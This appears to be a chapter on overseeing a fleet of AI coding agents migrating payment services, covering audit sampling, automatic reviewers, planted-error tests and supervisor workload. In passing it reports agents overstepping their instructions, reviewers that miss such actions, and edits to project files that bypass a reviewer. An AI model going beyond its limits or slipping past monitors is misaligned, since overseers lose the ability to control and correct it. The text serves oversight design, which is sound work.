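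Estimating how many of the 400 are bad requires a different split. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares ways to divide a fixed number of audits among groups of AI outputs, with at least one audit per group. One of them, Neyman allocation, makes each group's share proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Here the shares are almost equal, so each group gets 30 of the 60 inspections. The method works properly only if the engineer already knows the failure rates, so in practice the engineer has to guess the first split and should correct it using the early results.

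The uneven split also skews the combined results. On average, those 60 inspections would find 3.3 bad services, or 5.5%. This is higher than the true rate of 3.25% across all 400 because the sample heavily overrepresents complicated services. To correct for this, the engineer has to work out each group's rate separately and weight it by the size of the group.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the decision to inspect a service should depend not only on how likely a fault is, but also on the harm it would do, whether a reviewer could fix it and the resources a review would take. In the paper's test on public data, where 20% of outputs could be reviewed, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure of users' exposure to wrong answers. It did better on a second measure, but only under the benchmark's own assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.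 The evidence for a complicated formula is therefore modest. Considering harm does seem essential for payments, where a small chance of charging thousands of subscribers twice deserves more attention than a likely typing error.

Risk weighting can't reveal a fault in a place nobody considered risky. The engineer should keep some inspections random for that reason.

### Inspecting what an automatic reviewer flags

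An automatic reviewer can read all 400 services and compare each with the intent. Suppose it flags 90% of bad services and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. With 4 bad services, the expected numbers are:

- real flags: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
- false flags: 396 × 0.05 = 19.8
- all flags: 23.4, of which 3.6/23.4, or about 15%, are real

The engineer could inspect every flag in about two hours. In the same time, the engineer could inspect 23 services drawn at random, but would have only a 21% chance of finding at least one bad one.

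If the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each of the four bad services, it has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of catching them all and a 34% chance of missing at least one. But its misses may well be correlated, since a reviewer can share the agents' blind spots. In the extreme case, where it catches either all four or none, it has a 10% chance of missing all four.

Most of the flags are false because good services are much more common than bad ones. Raising the reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 99% would hardly change this, since only about 17% of its flags would be real. If it still caught 90% of bad services but wrongly flagged only 1% of good ones, it would raise about 8 flags, and nearly half would be real. Fewer false flags would also make it easier for the engineer to stay attentive.

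### How accurately AI models judge agents' work

The 90% and 5% are assumptions, and published figures vary widely. The test closest to the migration, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), simulated a customer-support desk that issues refunds. It copied correct runs by a scripted agent and inserted one known fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without checking whether the customer was eligible. This produced 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, all with labels known to be correct.

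An AI model that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the clean ones. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the model flagged the faulty run as often as the clean run it came from, so it detected none of these faults. When told to check every step, the same model flagged 86% of faulty runs and no clean ones, but it was poor at checking the reply. Mohammadi added four invented promises to replies, and the model always flagged one of them but flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

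A smaller model caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every clean run, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The careful reviewer raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of flags would point to real faults. Both models were small and old by the standards of 2026, so current ones may do considerably better.

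Larger models judged phone tasks fairly well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judgements with human labels on 931 runs by agents operating Android apps. The best combination of model and method agreed with the final human label 90.9% of the time, and the worst 76.4%. Two human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so some of the disagreement between the AI judges and the human labels may come from real ambiguity about what counts as success. Some models were too strict and others too lenient.

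About half of those runs were failures, so the accuracy figure is a poor guide when only 1% of the work is bad. A judge that wrongly rejected 9% of the 396 good services would raise about 36 false alarms.

Detailed criteria may help. In *iPrefBench* (2026), an AI judge that marked phone agents' work against explicit criteria agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 runs. The tasks and agents were different, so the criteria may not explain the higher agreement. Still, the result is a reason for the engineer to give the reviewer the purpose, the limits and the six checks instead of asking whether a service looks right.

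The false-alarm rate can be much lower in real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

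The reviewer works in two stages. A quick first filter misses 6.6% of those 52 actions and wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second look at the flagged actions removes nearly all the false alarms but raises the misses to 17%. If these rates for single actions carried over to whole services, the first filter alone would raise about 37 flags and have a 24% chance of missing at least one of the 4 bad services. Both stages together would raise about 5 flags and have a 53% chance of missing at least one. Anthropic wants few interruptions because its reviewer runs while people are working. An engineer who inspects finished services has less reason to keep flags low and can probably spare the extra two and a half hours.

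The miss rate also depends on how hard the cases are. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate for the same product in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. The account is second-hand, and the figure doesn't describe ordinary work because the test was designed to be difficult. One reported cause is that many risky changes were made by editing project files, which the product allows without sending the edits to the reviewer.

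### Testing the reviewer

The engineer needs to know how well the reviewer performs on this migration, and one way to find out is to inspect a small random sample of the services it did not flag. There would be about 377 of these, and the engineer might inspect 30 in two and a half hours. If a serious blind spot has caused the reviewer to miss 20 bad services, the sample has an 82% chance of including at least one of them. If the reviewer has missed only one, the chance is 8%.

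The sample can therefore show that the reviewer is unreliable but can't confirm that it is reliable, since even 30 clean inspections are compatible with 34 bad services among the 377. The sample should cover every type of service, because the reviewer may be reliable on one-off payments and unreliable on refunds. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) treats this as the usual situation, in which an AI signal is easy to get but its reliability is uneven and unknown.

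Planting faults is a faster way to measure the catch rate. The engineer could take 30 good services, put a known fault into a copy of each and see how many copies the reviewer flags. If it flags 27, the true catch rate for such faults is probably between 73% and 98%. The reviewer should check the originals too, because if it flags both versions, that isn't evidence that it detected the fault. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, so some of the planted faults should be based on real mistakes found earlier in the job.

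Whoever adjusts the reviewer shouldn't see all the test cases. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer, it kept one set of attacks hidden. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the reviewer caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

### How much review a quality target requires

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a mathematical model of where to spend limited review. Each result is either right or wrong, a reviewer catches a fixed share of the errors they look at, and the agents don't change their behaviour because someone reviews it. The model minimises the cost of oversight for a given quality target. It assumes that the cost rises with the square of the amount devoted to any one type of task. For a type of task that agents get right with probability *σ* before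 correction, the best allocation is proportional to

*σ* · √(*σ*(1 − *σ*))

up to a ceiling set by the agents' record. The expression is highest at *σ* = 0.75. Azevedo's explanation is that review does most good on work of middling quality, since very weak work needs redoing and very strong work rarely contains an error to find.

This rule formally allocates the share of work that agents do under oversight, but the explanation describes it as review effort. For an agent that is almost always right, the formula gives a share close to zero, which makes sense for review but is odd for delegation. The rule also leaves out the harm an error would do, so it would give simple and risky services the same treatment if the agents succeeded equally often at both.

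A second result is more directly useful. To raise quality from *σ* to a target *p* with a reviewer who catches a share *c* of errors, the reviewer must look at a fraction of the work of at least

(*p* − *σ*) / ((1 − *σ*) · *c*)

Suppose 95% of the services are good, the company wants 99%, and the engineer catches 90% of the faults in the services inspected. The engineer would then have to inspect 0.04/0.045, or 89%, of the services, which means 356 services and nearly 30 hours. This assumes that bad services are no more likely than good ones to be inspected. An automatic reviewer assumed to flag 90% of bad services and 5% of good ones would flag about 37, including 18 of the 20 bad ones. By inspecting only those 37, the engineer would fix about 16 and just reach the target in about three hours.

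Azevedo also warns about "masking", when corrections hide how well the agents work by themselves. If the engineer repairs 16 of 20 bad services before release, customers see 99% quality, but the agents achieved only 95%. In his simulations, a system that based autonomy on the corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. The engineer should log each service's original result before repairing it, and use that log to decide how much autonomy to give the agents.

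The model also estimates how long a system can run before someone must step in, by dividing its spare quality by the rate at which quality declines. In a reconstructed software workflow, the spare quality was 0.064 and the decline 0.012 per period, which gives about five periods. The formula overestimated these times by about 20% in simulation.

All this evidence comes from simulations built on the model's own assumptions and from that one reconstructed workflow. Nobody has tested the model on a working system of agents, and Azevedo did not compare it with strong existing methods for allocating review. He also lists agents that adapt to their reviewer as an open problem.

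### When checking isn't worth the supervisor's time

A review plan also depends on the supervisor carrying it out. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much of a task to delegate to an AI system and how hard to check the result. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*ₐ, checking detects a share *φ* of its errors and the worker can redo a task successfully with probability *p*_w, a fully delegated task succeeds with probability

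*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) · *φ* · *p*_w

More checking raises *φ* but takes effort. The worker weighs that effort against their own gains and losses, which may be much smaller than the employer's. Under these assumptions, the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. A tiny change in ability can therefore switch them between doing the work by hand, delegating with checks, and delegating without checks.

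A simplified version shows how this could affect the migration. Suppose every bad service that reaches customers creates an hour of extra work for the engineer and loses the company the equivalent of ten hours. When 10% of services are bad, a 5-minute inspection saves the engineer 6 minutes on average, so the engineer inspects them all. If better agents reduce the rate to 5%, an inspection saves the engineer only 3 minutes, so the engineer stops inspecting, even though each inspection would still save the company the equivalent of 30 minutes. As a result, 20 bad services reach customers with the better agents, up from none with the worse ones.

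Huang and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where a more capable AI system can lower the quality of the final work. Workers who overestimate the AI make the problem worse. People check more when they are rewarded for checks the employer can observe, though a company that paid per inspection would probably get quick ones. Counting the planted faults the engineer finds would be a better measure.

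The model covers one worker and one task, treats skill at checking as fixed and ignores learning. Its prediction of abrupt changes also depends on the worker's payoff rising linearly with the amount delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster than linearly, some workers delegate only part of the task. They used data from one radiology clinician to show how an employer could estimate the model's quantities, but did not test its predictions. The clinician was right on 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI help, which in the model implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors.

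### Dividing eight hours of review

Suppose the engineer has eight hours for inspections over the whole migration, enough for 96. A reasonable division would be:

| Use | Inspections | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Services where a fault would do the most harm | 20 | 1.7 |
| Services the automatic reviewer flags | About 23 | 1.9 |
| Random sample of unflagged services | 30 | 2.5 |
| Reserve for following up faults | About 23 | 1.9 |

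The agents should work in ten batches of 40 services, and the engineer should finish inspecting one batch before releasing it. The procedure for each batch is then:

1. Inspect the high-harm services, whatever the reviewer concluded about them.
2. Inspect every flagged service, and record whether the flag was real.
3. Have a program draw the random sample from the rest: eight services in the first batch, six in the second and two in each later batch.
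4. When an inspection finds a fault, use the reserve to look for the same cause in finished services, and add a check for it if software can run one.

Early inspections are more useful than late ones, because a misunderstanding found in the first batch can be corrected before it affects the other 360 services. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, similarly recommends starting with a 20% sample when a team has no past data, then reducing it as the error rate settles. For the first batch of 40 services, that means inspecting eight.

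Inspection should tighten quickly and loosen slowly. Bara would reduce an agent's autonomy immediately after a critical error, after two review periods in a row with too many errors, or when the team no longer has time to check properly. He would restore it only after several good periods. Bara describes his thresholds as estimates not tested in the field, but this approach makes sense when a missed fault does much more damage than an unnecessary inspection.

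In the migration, the engineer should respond to one wrong charge by halting the release of all similar services until they have found the cause. They should then inspect every service of that type until 20 in a row are clean. A minor fault, such as an unclear receipt, might only double the random sample in the next batch. The engineer can cut the sample after the second batch if all 14 random inspections were clean and the reviewer still catches planted faults. Fourteen clean inspections rule out only failure rates above about 19%, so the cut mainly saves time. The sample should never fall to zero, because the engineer could then not discover new kinds of fault that the reviewer doesn't recognise.

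The flags may also exceed the budget. If the reviewer raises ten in one batch instead of the expected two or three, the engineer will be tempted to skim them or make the reviewer less sensitive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance and, when the work exceeds it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. The engineer can do this most simply by holding back the next batch until they have spent the allotted 5 minutes on each flag in the current one.

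## Noticing and correcting departures from intent

Even careful inspection misses some faults, and customers may be the first to see them. Suppose customer support forwards the engineer three emails from subscribers to the same magazine, all asking why they paid twice this month. Agent 4 moved the magazine's service to the new library. The service has passed every check so far and is partway through its day of live use by 1% of customers.

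### Containing the fault and finding its cause

The engineer doesn't yet know whether anyone paid twice. Returning the 1% to the old version takes only minutes, so the engineer should do that first and investigate afterwards. If the complaints are mistaken, the company will have lost only part of a day's live testing.

The payment records show one charge for each customer. But each customer got two receipts: one from the magazine's service, as before, and one from the new library, which sends its own by default. Nobody lost money, but customers noticed the move, so this is still a departure from intent.

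The right fix depends on why agent 4 left the setting on. If the library's maker added the receipts in an update after the tests, agent 4 did nothing wrong, and the engineer has to retest every service that passed with the earlier version. If the instructions covered receipts and the agent overlooked that instruction, repeating it may not help, and an automatic check would be more reliable. If the agent's log shows that it read a clear limit and crossed it anyway, the engineer should take away the access that allowed this.

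Suppose the engineer had earlier told all the agents that customers must recognise everything the company sends them. The subscribers did recognise both receipts, so agent 4 followed the rule. The engineer's stated intent didn't cover this problem, so other agents have probably caused it too. A search for the same setting finds it in 9 of the 120 finished services.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What it costs |
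|---|---|---|
| Question | The engineer can't tell whether there is a departure, and waiting does little harm | A few minutes |
| Correction | The cause is clear and the rest of the agent's work is sound | Another review of the changed work |
| Pause | The harm could grow while the engineer investigates | The agent's idle time, and delays for any agent that needs its work |
| Rollback | The fault is reaching customers and the earlier version worked | Any work done since that version |
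| Full stop | An agent has crossed a serious limit, or the cause may affect every agent | Idle time for all 12 agents, and perhaps half-finished changes |

The magazine needed an immediate rollback and now needs a correction. Stopping all 12 agents for half an hour would lose six agent-hours, which is a lot for a duplicate receipt. That loss would be small compared with the possible harm if the records had shown real double charges, because every agent uses the same library and could be repeating the fault.

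Correcting an agent while it runs often fails. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that giving the right context to an agent that had gone wrong didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Some participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to go back to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. They also wanted to suggest alternatives when an agent asked for approval, rather than only accept or reject its proposal. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists selective undo, which reverses one action and keeps the others, among the established ways to help people stay in control of software.

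For code, the version history serves much the same purpose. The engineer can give a fresh copy of the agent the version it submitted and the corrected instruction, and keep the rest of its work on the magazine. The new version needs another review. Developers in the interview study felt they had to reread everything after each fix, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. The engineer can shorten this review by comparing the two versions, rejecting any change unrelated to receipts, and rerunning all six checks.

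### Stranded agents and actions nobody can undo

By now, agent 4 is moving a second subscription service and may be making the same mistake there, so the engineer pauses the agent. But agents 6 and 10 need invoice numbers that this service issues. The shared picture should show them that work on the service is on hold and when to expect news. Meanwhile, they could test with made-up invoice numbers in the right format, or each start on one of the 254 services that no agent has begun.

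The timing of a stop can also matter. If agent 4 is halfway through copying 10,000 subscriptions to the new library, an immediate stop could leave some customers listed in both the old and new systems, and that night's renewals might charge them twice. The stop command should normally let an agent finish or reverse its current step, unless that step is causing the harm. For long steps, the engineer should decide beforehand where the agent can safely stop.

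The engineer can't take back the duplicate receipts, but can prevent more, repair the consequences and tell the people affected. Customer support probably only needs to explain the mistake to customers who ask, since an apology to everyone would be a third message about one payment. If customers had paid twice, the company should refund all of them and tell them without waiting for complaints. The engineer should also save agent 4's log before deleting its sandbox, which may hold the only record of what happened.

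Recovery from agents' mistakes is worth rehearsing. Zhu and Cai find much more evidence that agents can act than that anyone can recover from their mistakes, and researchers have often tested recovery only in environments they can reset. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. The engineer has assumed that restoring the old code takes minutes, and should time the process in the test environment before relying on it.

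### Changing the intent for every agent

The rule "Never let the new library send receipts" would fix the problem at the magazine, but customers of any service that doesn't send its own receipts would get none. A better rule is that customers should receive the same messages as before, once each. This also covers refund notices and renewal reminders.

The new rule goes into the shared picture, and each of the 12 agents should confirm it before its next release. The engineer can ask two or three of them how the rule applies to a refund notice, as in the earlier read-back.

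The rule also needs a check, which can count the messages each version sends for the recorded orders. The engineer should first run the check on agent 4's original version, which ought to fail, and then on the repaired version, which ought to pass. The engineer can then run it on all 120 finished services. It should find the nine that the search found, and perhaps others that send duplicates for a different reason.

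### How experienced developers oversee agents

The engineer in the example responds to signs of trouble instead of watching every step, which seems to be how many experienced developers already work. In a study published in June 2026, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 16 used agents several times a week for professional work. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, then grouped the answers into themes.

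They found that developers used four forms of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, developers set its permissions and wrote standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. Developers then planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces or writing the most important lines of code themselves. Real-time monitoring was rare, and most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, relying instead on rough cues such as an unusually long run. Review after the agent had finished was the form they discussed most.

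This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, because people can react to a cue without watching the whole run.

The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Some skimmed, and some treated a sensible plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When they didn't know a subject, they often trusted the agent. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit". Another gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, although two agents can make the same mistake.

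Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary when there is more output than anyone could check, not as laziness. That is fair, but it doesn't make them reliable. For example, an engineer who accepted passing tests as proof would have released the magazine's service to everyone.

The study can't show how common any of these practices are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The before, during and after pattern came partly from the interview questions. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Monitoring may matter more when an agent works for an hour on a payment service.

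### Why people who mostly watch become less able to step in

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the basic problem with automating an industrial plant's routine work but keeping an operator to take over when something fails. Taking over requires practical skill to stabilise the process and mental skill to diagnose the fault. Experienced operators could bring a process to a new level smoothly with the minimum number of actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. These skills deteriorate without use, so automating the routine work deprives operators of the practice they need to handle failures.

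A supervisor with the necessary skills can still fail to look. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this with people who supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both cases, so the dullness of watching doesn't fully explain the misses. Busy people seem to give less attention to steady automation, and an engineer with 12 agents is always busy. Setting aside time to inspect the agents' work without answering their questions would probably help.

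Someone who checks on the agents may still have lost track of the situation, which researchers call being out of the loop. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel and Pinciroli (2019) had 14 pairs of students direct eight robots that moved objects into place. In one version, one student could only say where an object should go, while the other positioned individual robots. The first student interacted with the system significantly less than the second and was less engaged. When both students could use both kinds of control, the difference in their activity was no longer significant, but the first student had much more to do. The comparison is imperfect because the restricted students also had different parts of the job. The study also measured awareness by the students' own rankings, not by testing whether they noticed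 a failure.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the automation conundrum with a "lumberjack" analogy, in which a taller tree falls harder. The obvious remedy is for the engineer to keep doing some of the work. Realistically, that means moving two or three of the harder services by hand and repairing an occasional fault without an agent's help. If moving a service by hand takes three hours, moving one from every batch of 40 would take 30 hours, nearly four times the whole inspection budget.

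### How many errors people catch in agents' work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test with AI agents, a laboratory experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant received six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visible tests in two, and in the other two contained a defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

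Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks where the tests had passed. On 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Outcome | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
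| Examined a plausible risk that was not the problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Nearly everyone checked something, but often the check could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The engineer should therefore start by asking what a particular fault would look like, then create a case that would reveal it.

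Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed. The differences by skill level fit Bainbridge's view that stepping in depends on skill at the underlying work, but they don't show that using agents erodes that skill.

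A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a defect that the tests missed came immediately after a failed test, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This resembles the complacency in the older experiments, except that it appeared after a single success. The evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second figure. Across all the tasks, participants did about equally well before and after the visible failure. The experiment also did not vary the agent's overall reliability, so it does not directly replicate the 1993 study.

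Other studies, including the trace experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, also find that people miss a lot. Long and colleagues report that 94% of developers in another study missed harmful changes made by an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how people take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

A person who detects few errors can still make a useful contribution. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that people ran with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors, and agents caught many of the others. The human rarely made the repairs, but in one case noticed that the measurements had shifted towards the wrong type of structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. A similar division of work is sensible for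 the migration, with agents searching the code and logs while the engineer asks whether the result makes sense to a customer.

### Testing the oversight with planted errors

The engineer can't learn their own detection rate from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many errors they missed. A colleague can measure it by planting errors, as the engineer does to test the automatic reviewer. For each batch of 40 services, the colleague copies two finished services, puts a harmless error in each copy, and keeps a private list. The engineer inspects the copies along with the ordinary services. The copies stay in the test environment, where a program blocks their release. The engineer agrees to the test beforehand but doesn't know which services contain a planted error.

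Over ten batches, this gives 20 planted errors and takes about 1.7 hours at 5 minutes per inspection. The errors should differ in type. One might add a few cents to a refund and another might send a receipt in the wrong language. The colleague can also use a practice agent that has stopped responding, to test whether the engineer notices trouble on the shared picture. The results might look like this:

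| Measure | How to calculate it | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Planted errors found, divided by all planted errors | 14 of 20, or 70% |
| False alarms | Sound services that the engineer reported as faulty | 2 of 40 |
| Time to notice | Median time from the first visible sign, with missed errors counted as slower than any found | 50 minutes |
| Quality of the correction | Found errors that the engineer removed without causing another | 11 of 14 |
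| Workload | Time per inspection, and a short questionnaire about effort | 7 minutes, when the plan allowed 5 |
| Recovery | Time from the decision to act until tests pass and waiting agents have resumed | 25 minutes |

The detection rate means little without the false alarms, as with the automatic reviewer. Averaging the time over only the errors found would make someone who missed all the difficult ones look quick. The engineer found 14 of the 20 errors but properly corrected only 11, or 55% of the total.

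Dissanayake's participants showed that confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed only one of the two defects that the tests missed. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task they got right than for the one they got wrong. A rating that is unusually low for that person could therefore be a reason to inspect a service again.

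Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. With 14 found, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, assuming each error has the same independent chance of detection. With 70 found out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%, but those inspections would use the whole eight-hour budget.

The difference affects the earlier sampling calculations, which assumed perfect inspections. If each inspection catches 70% of faults, the engineer needs about 300 inspections, rather than 211, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 4 bad services. If each catches 88%, about 240 would be enough. At 46%, even inspecting all 400 services would give only about a 91% chance. The engineer would do better to improve the inspections than to add more of them.

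### Why planted errors may be easier to find

The 70% may still be too high for real faults. A colleague can plant only errors they have thought of, and the engineer has probably thought of many of them too. A planted error is also usually a single change to an otherwise sound service, while a real one can run through the whole design and come with a convincing explanation from the agent. The duplicate receipts came from a gap in the intent, and a colleague who knew the same rules might never have thought to plant that error.

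Knowing about the test also changes how people work. After learning that they had failed a task, one of Dissanayake's participants suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second round. Participants as a whole fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of this rise, but an engineer who expects planted errors will probably also be more careful than usual. That helps the migration while the test lasts, but it makes the result a poor guide to how carefully engineers work on ordinary days.

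The score can also depend heavily on which errors are chosen. In the experiment, participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time, a larger difference than the researchers had expected from their pilot. A colleague who chose mostly subtle errors could make the engineer look worse than they are.

The detection rate is therefore most useful for comparisons, such as whether a new screen helps or whether performance drops late in the day, provided the planted errors are similarly hard to detect in each case. The engineer should also record every real fault that appears in a service they had inspected and approved, since these are misses too.

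The misses are worth examining one by one. If the engineer never opened the relevant part of a service, they may need more time or a better order of inspection. If they opened it but ran a test that could not have exposed the error, they need a more specific question. If they saw the evidence but misread it, a second reader would probably help more than another test.

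## How many agents one supervisor can oversee

One engineer may not have enough time in a day to answer 12 agents' requests and to inspect and correct their work. The number of agents one person can oversee depends largely on neglect time, which is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person spends on each request. In the migration, neglect time averages 30 minutes and interaction time is 5 minutes.

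### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out combines the two into an estimate of how many similar agents one supervisor can handle. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it for robots in 2003.

An agent in the migration works for 30 minutes, gets 5 minutes of the engineer's attention and starts work again, so its full cycle takes 35 minutes. In that time, the engineer can attend to seven agents for 5 minutes each. In general:

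fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

For the migration, this is 35/5 = 7 agents. If the agents take perfect turns, six are working at any moment while the engineer deals with the seventh. Twelve agents would need 60 minutes of the engineer's attention every 35 minutes.

Fan-out is also one divided by the share of the supervisor's time that a single agent takes up, which here is 5/35, or about 14%. Researchers can therefore estimate fan-out without giving anyone a whole fleet. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked remotely with a search-and-rescue robot and solved puzzles when it didn't need their attention. Fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. These figures imply the robots took up about 43% and 60% of a person's time, so one person couldn't have managed three of either kind.

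Both inputs are easy to measure wrongly. Neglect time ends when the work stops being acceptable, which may be long before the agent asks for anything. An agent that misreads a discount rule after 10 minutes and keeps working for another 40 has a neglect time of 10 minutes, not 50. Interaction time includes finding the request, remembering what the service does and checking that the agent has understood the answer. If all that takes the engineer 10 minutes instead of 5, fan-out drops from 7 to 4.

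### Adding the time agents spend waiting

In practice, agents need the engineer at irregular times. Three may need help at once, and then none for 20 minutes. Queueing theory can estimate how long they wait. The right model is a finite-source queue, in which all requests come from a fixed group, so an agent that is already waiting can't make another request.

Let *N* be the number of agents and *r* the interaction time divided by the neglect time, which is 1/6 here. *P*₀ is the share of time when no agent needs the engineer, and it follows from

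1/*P*₀ = 1 + *N* · *r* + *N*(*N* − 1) · *r*² + … + *N*! · *r*ᴺ

The terms after the first show how likely it is that one, two or more agents need attention at once, compared with none. For seven agents, the sum is 5.404, so *P*₀ is about 0.185 and the engineer is busy 81.5% of the time. From that, the other figures follow:

- agents working, on average: 0.815/*r* = 0.815 × 6 = 4.9
- length of an agent's full cycle: 7 × 5/0.815 = 43 minutes
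- average wait before the engineer responds: 43 − 30 − 5 = 8 minutes

The same method gives the other rows below.

| Agents | Neglect time | Agents working, on average | Average wait | Engineer busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 minutes | 3.2 | 3 minutes | 53% |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 3.8 | 4 minutes | 64% |
| 6 | 30 minutes | 4.4 | 6 minutes | 74% |
| 7 | 30 minutes | 4.9 | 8 minutes | 81% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 5.3 | 11 minutes | 88% |
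| 10 | 30 minutes | 5.7 | 17 minutes | 96% |
| 12 | 30 minutes | 5.9 | 26 minutes | 99% |
| 12 | 60 minutes | 9.6 | 10 minutes | 80% |

Going from seven agents to 12 adds only about one working agent on average. The engineer can answer at most 12 requests an hour, and each answer keeps an agent working for half an hour, so an average of no more than six agents can be working at once, however many the company runs. Suppose moving a service takes an hour of agent work. Seven agents would finish all 400 services in about 82 hours, and 12 agents in about 67. In both cases, the engineer would spend about 67 hours answering 800 requests.

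Doubling the neglect time helps much more. Twelve agents would then finish in about 42 hours and need 33 hours of the engineer's time. Halving the interaction time to 2.5 minutes would also keep 9.6 agents working, and would cut the average wait to 5 minutes. But the engineer could shorten interactions by checking less carefully, which would look like an improvement in the calculation.

The model assumes that the engineer handles requests one at a time in order of arrival, that agents need help independently of one another, and that a waiting agent does nothing. It also assumes that working times and interaction times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. This last assumption matters for seven agents but makes little difference for 12. If every agent worked for exactly 30 minutes and then needed exactly 5 minutes of help, seven could take turns without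 waiting, but 12 would each wait 25 minutes per round because the engineer would need an hour to help them all.

The other assumptions could be wrong in either direction. If the payment company's test server goes down and all seven agents ask for help together, the last one waits half an hour. If inspections and other duties take a third of the engineer's day, the ceiling drops from six working agents to four. But an agent that starts on another service while it waits loses less time. The calculation also leaves out any harm done during the wait. In Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *Reverse to Advance*, a robot arm that can't reset its own workspace returns to its home position and waits safely for an operator. A service that is charging customers twice could keep overcharging them during an 8-minute wait.

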